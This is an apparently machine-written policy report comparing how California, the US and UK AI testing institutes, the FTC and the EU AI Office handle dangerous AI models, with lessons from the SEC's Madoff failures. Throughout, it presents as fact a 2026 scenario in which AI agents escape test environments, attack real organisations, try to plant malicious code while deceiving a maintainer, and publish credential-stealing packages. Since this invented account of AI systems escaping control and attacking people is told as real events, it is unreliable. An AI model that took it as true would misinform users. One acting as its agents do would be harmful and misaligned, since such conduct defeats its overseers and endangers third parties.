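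The shutdown power would fill the gap that the Institute for Law & AI identified. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

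Such an order would work best against a danger that lasts for days or a company that refuses to act. It could do little about a fast incident. Bonta's complaint describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company's systems detected the problem within minutes, but the test ran for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A report sent 48 hours later would have reached Cal OES long after the test ended. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists a recommendation that developers prove they can shut down their own models, which would be more useful for incidents like this.

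Wider reporting would help Cal OES notice a pattern, such as the misbehaviour OpenAI saw in the weeks leading up to the July breach, before it resulted in a disaster. It would also create much more work. If OpenAI had reported each of its 80 losses of control, and an analyst had needed three working days for each (an invented figure), this one company's reports would have taken 240 working days, about a year of one person's time. Licensed auditors could do some of the checking, but officials would still need their own experts to decide whether the evidence was compelling enough to shut down a model, and to defend that decision in court.

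The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and members can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

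## Expert testers without power to order changes: the US and UK institutes

The American and British governments each run a body that tests AI models, often before their public release. The staff can understand a warning about a dangerous model and often find the danger themselves. But neither body can order a developer to fix a model or delay its release, and each needs the developer's consent to get access to the model. In June 2026 the US government did force a developer to act, though its testers had little to do with the decision. In September the US government asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers.

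### What developers hand over

Both institutes were founded in 2023. The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

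Developers give both bodies access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US centre since 2024. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, every major American developer was taking part, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

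The agreements can give testers access that ordinary customers don't get. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what a model is able to do. With the filters on, a model might fail a test only because a filter blocked the request.

Neither body has legal powers to match this access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the British body the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation. In reply to a parliamentary question in July 2025 about whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament,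 *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That works for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but it leaves a gap before release, when AISI does much of its testing and the model has no point of use.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts the US centre's funding this year at $15 million because it includes half of a two-year federal loan. It says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

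The American staff are few but well qualified. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, is the centre's head of AI safety. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told Congress in July that the centre needs more money to attract people who could easily earn more elsewhere. A House bill would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

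The US institute's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic for his removal. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since.

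In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the centre kept testing and working with other agencies. Some secrecy about a model's hacking abilities is defensible, but the halt covered all the assessments. Five months later, the centre had not resumed publishing.

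The centre has also moved closer to the president. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

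Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security issue pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

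The promise of influence is worth taking seriously, because even an independent tester is of little use if nobody consults it. But the arrangement is harder to accept now that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, because outsiders can no longer compare them with what the White House did. An official could tone down a finding without anyone outside the government knowing.

### The order that worked without the testers

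On 12 June the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it also applied to foreign governments. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users.

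The department used its export powers, although an executive order earlier that month had said the government was not creating a licensing regime for AI models (Insurance Journal, 2026). The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later. To get the ban lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government wider early access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

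OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models without being ordered to. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release them only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that this should not become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

The government could therefore change a release quickly. The testers belonged to the same department that issued the ban, and they seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle between advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president. Although the Commerce Department had both the expertise and the authority, no rule required the officials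 who used the authority to consult the experts.

### What happens to a British finding

The UK's AISI appears to have more influence than its US counterpart, though it has no more power to order changes. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

The UK AISI's findings do reach developers. Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre, according to Transformer. American secrecy may partly explain the difference. An entry on a system card shows that the company received a finding, but not that it repaired the flaw or would have delayed the release to do so.

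Two of AISI's findings had a visible effect outside the AI companies. AISI tested Anthropic's first Mythos model and judged it substantially better at cyberattacks than anything it had assessed before. It also estimated that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which raises the yearly increase from nearly threefold to eightfold. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, the UK government had included both findings in a warning to companies, its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The letter gave businesses that read it good reason to bring forward their security work, but it could not require them to do so, and it placed no limit on the model.

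British ministers can also only ask developers to be careful. According to Tech.eu, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them in October, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He added that Britain would legislate wherever necessary.

Members of Parliament have had more trouble reaching AISI than ministers have. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

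### Britain loses early access

In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 1 September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched the next version, Mythos 5.1.

Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed Politico's explanation that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. By then Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. However, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's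 GPT-6 Astra before release.

A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous if attackers get it, and each additional holder is another place it could leak from. A short American head start could also give defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds.

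This may leave flaws in the model itself unnoticed. AISI has several times the money and staff of the US centre, and a record of finding vulnerabilities that developers considered worth listing. Any weakness it would have found in the safeguards of Mythos 5.1 remained in a model that American organisations were already using. The request also left more of the work to the US centre, which had no permanent director at the time.

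On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request (Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan confirmed the change the next day, and AISI was soon testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

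Narayan was confident about the current generation of models, but when asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### The testers' own incident

Meanwhile, AISI had to report an incident of its own. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a cybersecurity challenge. Some agents had gone beyond the exercise and were acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

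AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The 8% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

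AISI first briefed the NCSC and other authorities on the day it discovered the activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It then told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had approached. The public account followed on 4 August, a week after the discovery.

The NCSC was a sensible first choice, since it could judge whether the activity threatened anyone else. But the software's maintainers had the most urgent use for the information, because they could immediately check whether anything harmful had got into their project. AISI's account says that GitHub was told before publication, but it does not give the date or say how soon the maintainers were told.

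AISI acknowledges in the report that it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, and that it caught the agents through general security monitoring. It also admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In several cases, it says, only human vigilance prevented something worse.

Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI was set up to identify such behaviour. That gives AISI too much credit, because the test was not looking for it. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes a better case for the institute, which is that AISI disclosed choices that might otherwise have come out only when a victim discovered them. The article also calls for near misses to be recorded in a common format across countries. Voluntary US guidance on such "control incidents",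 published on 16 October, does not provide one.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September. By then it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The pause overlapped with the American restriction, so for most of September AISI, the better-funded of the two testers, was not running its most demanding cyber tests and lacked access to some of the newest models.

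AISI also planned an outside review by the nonprofit METR. In October, AISI published a further study of why the agents behaved as they did, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. No law required AISI to publish any of this. The government now plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

### An agency that can demand answers

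The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel firms to produce documents and their executives to testify. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the inquiry could change how the company designs its models.

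| | US centre | AISI | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of information | Tests of models | Tests of models | Company records and testimony |
| Needs the company's consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual timing | Before release | Before release | After a suspected violation |
| Can bring a case against the company | No | No | Yes, under consumer protection law |

With a subpoena, the FTC can learn things that no test would reveal, such as what managers knew about an incident and when. But it has to connect a danger to an unfair or deceptive practice. A company that openly described its model would be hard to accuse of deception, however dangerous the model was. And if the company never tested the model for a particular ability, the FTC could subpoena every file and still not learn whether the model has it.

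### Whether testers should have powers

The best reason to keep testing voluntary is that testers get more access when developers cooperate. De Zoete credits AISI's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers. A company that thinks a tester may block its product has reason to send the model late, leave the filters on and answer only the questions it is asked. Analysts already expected the June executive order to complicate companies' release plans, because security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release.

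Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted tester finds 20 serious flaws in a model and the developer voluntarily repairs 80% of them, or 16. A tester with legal powers gets less help and finds only 12, but can insist on all 12 repairs. The voluntary arrangement does better. If $n$ is the number of flaws found and $r$ the share repaired, powers increase the number of repairs only when

$$n_{\text{powers}}\, r_{\text{powers}} > n_{\text{trust}}\, r_{\text{trust}}$$

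This sum counts every flaw equally, but the four flaws the developer leaves alone may matter more than the 16 it fixes. A developer will readily make easy repairs, and is most likely to refuse one that would delay a launch or make the product noticeably worse. Trust therefore works least well where the developer has most to lose, which is also where an order would be most valuable.

Voluntary access can also end without warning, as it did for AISI in September. Companies can limit what the private evaluators they invite are able to see. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

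A legal right to test models before release would solve part of this problem, and it would help the American centre more than the British one. If Britain had had such a law in September, Anthropic would have faced a British statute and a conflicting White House request. Britain could at most have kept the untested model off its own market, which would have denied British companies a tool for finding their own weaknesses while American companies kept it.

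A law could also separate testing from enforcement by guaranteeing testers access and leaving orders to a regulator, which would have to respond in writing to serious findings within a set time. Developers would still lose some trust in the testers, since a bad result might lead to an order. But testers could keep working with a company's engineers without deciding its penalties, and officials could no longer ignore a test result without leaving a record. In the US, such a rule would have required the Commerce Department to explain in June what its own experts had found and why it acted as it did.

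Congress is considering less than this. The House bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis and order a study of whether it needs more authority or should move out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the extra money to let the centre do slightly more of its current work, and do it slightly better. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

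## A regulator with legal powers: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal powers that the American and British testers lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to make developers hand over documents, open their models to testing and, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from sale. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early December the Commission had sent both companies questions and was preparing formal investigations, but had not ordered either to change anything.

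### What developers must send

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

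A Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more questions, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not. A signatory sends the Office:

- a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and what it will do if a model becomes more dangerous. The Office gets it within five business days of the company adopting it.
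- a model report for each new model, with test results, the risk assessment and the safeguards, by the time the model goes on sale
- a report of any serious incident.

The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies by act legal, covers the duty in detail.

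| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Infrastructure probably comes first because a failing power grid goes on doing damage, and a quick response can limit it.

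The company must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, so it can file the first report before it finishes investigating. The first report identifies the model and the people harmed, and describes the chain of events. It also includes any steps the company recommends to the Office or national authorities, which gives officials initial actions to consider. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)).

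### Twenty-seven more recipients

Each of the EU's 27 member states must name authorities to enforce the parts of the Act that the AI Office doesn't. In the Act's preamble, the European Union (2024) asks model providers to report serious incidents to these authorities as well as to the Commission.

Incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are reported differently, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The system's maker reports to a national authority, which must immediately notify the Commission. If a hospital's diagnostic tool, built on a large developer's model, harmed a patient, the toolmaker would report to the national authority. The developer would report to the AI Office if it learned that its model had contributed. If the national authority could not get information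 it needed about the model from the developer, the Office would have up to 30 days to supply it, which is quick enough for an investigation but too slow for an emergency.

Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities. A year later, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on countries designating and funding them properly, but did not say how many had done so. The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because countries were late setting up their authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A developer that wants to warn a national authority about a model may therefore find no authority ready to receive the warning.

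Companies may also have to report the same AI incident under several laws. It may be a personal-data breach under the EU's privacy law (GDPR), a security incident under its network security law (NIS2) and, at a bank, an IT failure under its financial resilience law (DORA). According to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), the AI Act's reporting duty comes on top of these, though the Commission says it wants to avoid double reporting. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, financial firms would file an extra AI report only if an incident affected fundamental rights (A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*).

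The draft guidance concerns high-risk systems, and duplication is a weaker objection to reports about models. When a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim reports what it lost and the developer reports what its model did, and neither could write the other's report.

### A definition written for products

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI, which also criticised the gaps in SB 53, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this definition fits finished products better than models. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared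 in late 2022, and those rules rely on the old definition.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing made public suggests a violation of fundamental rights serious enough to trigger the reporting duty. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which seems to cover only physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI's agents could therefore break into another company without OpenAI having to report it. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger the duty either until someone used the copy to cause harm.

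The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code of Practice sets the five-day deadline for reporting them. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty is meant to inform the Office of dangers it can't see for itself, and EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording.

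This only partly solves the problem. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. A breach "related to the model" might mean only an attack on the model, though the guidelines also give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that breaches caused by the model itself count too. It's unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious, or whether a near miss counts. LawAI also wants the Office to confirm that the duty covers a sharp rise in other risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, before any harm results.

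OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Office, but not an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report it. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the Office about the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. If that break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day limit expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government.

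LawAI suggests clarifying the duty to report and rewarding companies that do so. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation rules go further and protect people from sanctions when they report. The Office could offer a milder version of this protection by treating a company as acting in good faith if it reports every incident.

### Models that are still being tested

A wider definition would not help if the Act does not apply to the model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

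Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such tests out of the Office's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, agree that the current rules do not cover the testing phase, and say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the law applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

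LawAI offers a narrower argument for covering the Hugging Face breach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The reporting duty covers incidents to which a model contributed indirectly, so Sol's involvement could trigger a report, which would then have to cover the internal model too. But this argument depends on OpenAI happening to release Sol during the incident, and it would fail if the internal model had acted alone.

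Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Covering such agents is the better policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale. But the Act may not be best read that way, and a company facing a large fine has good reason to ask a court. The Commission may be able to avoid the question by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to people familiar with its plans (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

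### Four powers, one of them used

Christoph describes powers that are meant to escalate.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers from a provider | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help | None |
| Require measures | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
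| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Office can evaluate a model when a provider's documents are not enough, or when its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Before it orders a remedy, it can negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding.

The European Commission planned to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" rather than orders. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Commission's first tool of choice and says this would not change in August.

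Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported them by the 26th. According to Mondaq, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data, and went to firms that had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal talks. A separate set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The figure of 30 is therefore weak evidence of how closely the Office was watching for dangerous models.

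In September, Regnier told providers it was "high time" they got their house in order, and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it sent them on 6 November, 96 days after it gained its powers, while Bloomberg's sources say the first questions about the incidents went out in October. Both dates are after 20 September, when, California alleges in its lawsuit, another OpenAI agent escaped from a test.

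Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Office still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Sometimes the companies themselves did not know what their agents were doing. The Office therefore asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

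The Office can compel a developer to search its records, but the Office must know enough to ask. Reports that arrive one at a time do not show how many others are missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the European Commission on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg expects formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

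### About 125 people

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, which does not say how many are engineers. In July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). It is unclear whether the figure of 125 includes them.

Only some of the Office's staff monitor the most capable models, in a unit that Christoph calls small. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, which is more than the whole Office employs now. The Office's duties have also grown to include supervising AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

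The Office can get outside help from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members, and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing and evaluation. The Commission's August announcement gives no budget for this work. Christoph warns that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so money alone might not be enough.

The shortage matters because much of what the Office receives is companies' reports about themselves. Uuk reports that three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. Verifying computing power is especially important because a company that understated it could escape the extra duties. Benifei says staffing is nowhere near enough to match the risks.

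### Five months to get a model

European officials have so far obtained models by asking for them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos preview to selected companies, and British testers also had access. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*).

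In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Later that month, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission (Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*). The American export ban in June then cut ENISA off, while some early users, including Cisco, kept their access to the Mythos preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

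ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer and five months after the preview. Anthropic had replaced that model with Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and ENISA did not get the new version, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

ENISA had to negotiate because the AI Act does not empower it to demand a model. The AI Office can, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. That power should help if a company is merely reluctant, but much less if the US government forbade the company to comply. An EU official told AFP that problems with access could recur, and that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends so much on their technology. Donald Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

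Christoph finds some encouragement in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of its main duties taking effect in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take compliance more seriously once the Commission asked questions and published preliminary findings. At that pace, a fine over the July 2026 breach would not come before the end of 2027. The Office could require safer testing sooner, or accept a binding promise of it.

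## Regulators that had the warning and the power: the SEC and the US car safety agency

The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to show whether legal authority is enough. Two American regulators have longer records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, could demand Bernard Madoff's records and take his testimony, but it received complaints about his business for 16 years before he confessed to fraud in December 2008. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety agency, could force General Motors (GM) to recall cars, but it received evidence of a deadly ignition switch for more than a decade before GM began its recall in February 2014.

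### Six complaints about Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money instead of earning returns. After he confessed, the SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out why the agency had missed the scheme. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints.

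| Received | Complaint | What the SEC opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An unregistered firm offered "100%" safe investments, which it placed entirely through Madoff | An examination and an investigation, aimed mainly at the firm |
| May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator, argued that Madoff's returns were impossible | An investigation, after the third version |
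| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff traded as many options as he claimed | An examination |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal emails, which SEC examiners came across, explained why his account of his trading must be false | An examination |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million suspected a massive scheme | Nothing separate |
| December 2006, with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff had mixed a client's assets with his firm's | Nothing separate |

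The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* notes that the SEC arguably received eight complaints, because Markopolos submitted three versions of his and the staff dismissed the first two entirely.

Markopolos called his 2005 version "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". It listed about 30 warning signs and rated a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He had needed about four hours to suspect fraud, but his team spent several hundred more documenting it, according to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*.

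One of the main arguments takes little financial knowledge to follow. Madoff said he traded huge numbers of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. Every option trade needs someone on the other side. The 2004 emails explained that the exchanges did not handle enough options for Madoff's claims to be true, and that he could not plausibly have found anyone to trade that many with him privately.

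### The check nobody finished

Kotz's expert consultants said the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. SEC staff came close to doing this several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the clearing house that processes share trades, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review.

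SEC staff twice received answers that should have alarmed them. A financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The assistant director who received this reply did not follow it up, and the examiners testified that they never saw it. During the investigation prompted by Markopolos, the brokers' body reported that Madoff had held no options on a particular date, but the investigators took no further steps.

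After the 2003 and 2004 complaints, two different offices began almost identical examinations. They ran them at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. Both teams concentrated on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) and made no serious attempt to find out whether he was trading at all.

Inexperience explains some of this. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes Inspector General Kotz's finding that one team was made up entirely of lawyers, mostly with general litigation backgrounds. Examiners described "a trial by fire kind of job" with no training. The investigators who handled Markopolos's complaint turned down his offers of more evidence and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. The Washington Times (2009)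 reported that Kotz also told senators that junior staff were "too trusting" and got too little support from their supervisors. He found no evidence that senior officials had interfered or that anyone's connections to Madoff's family had influenced the work.

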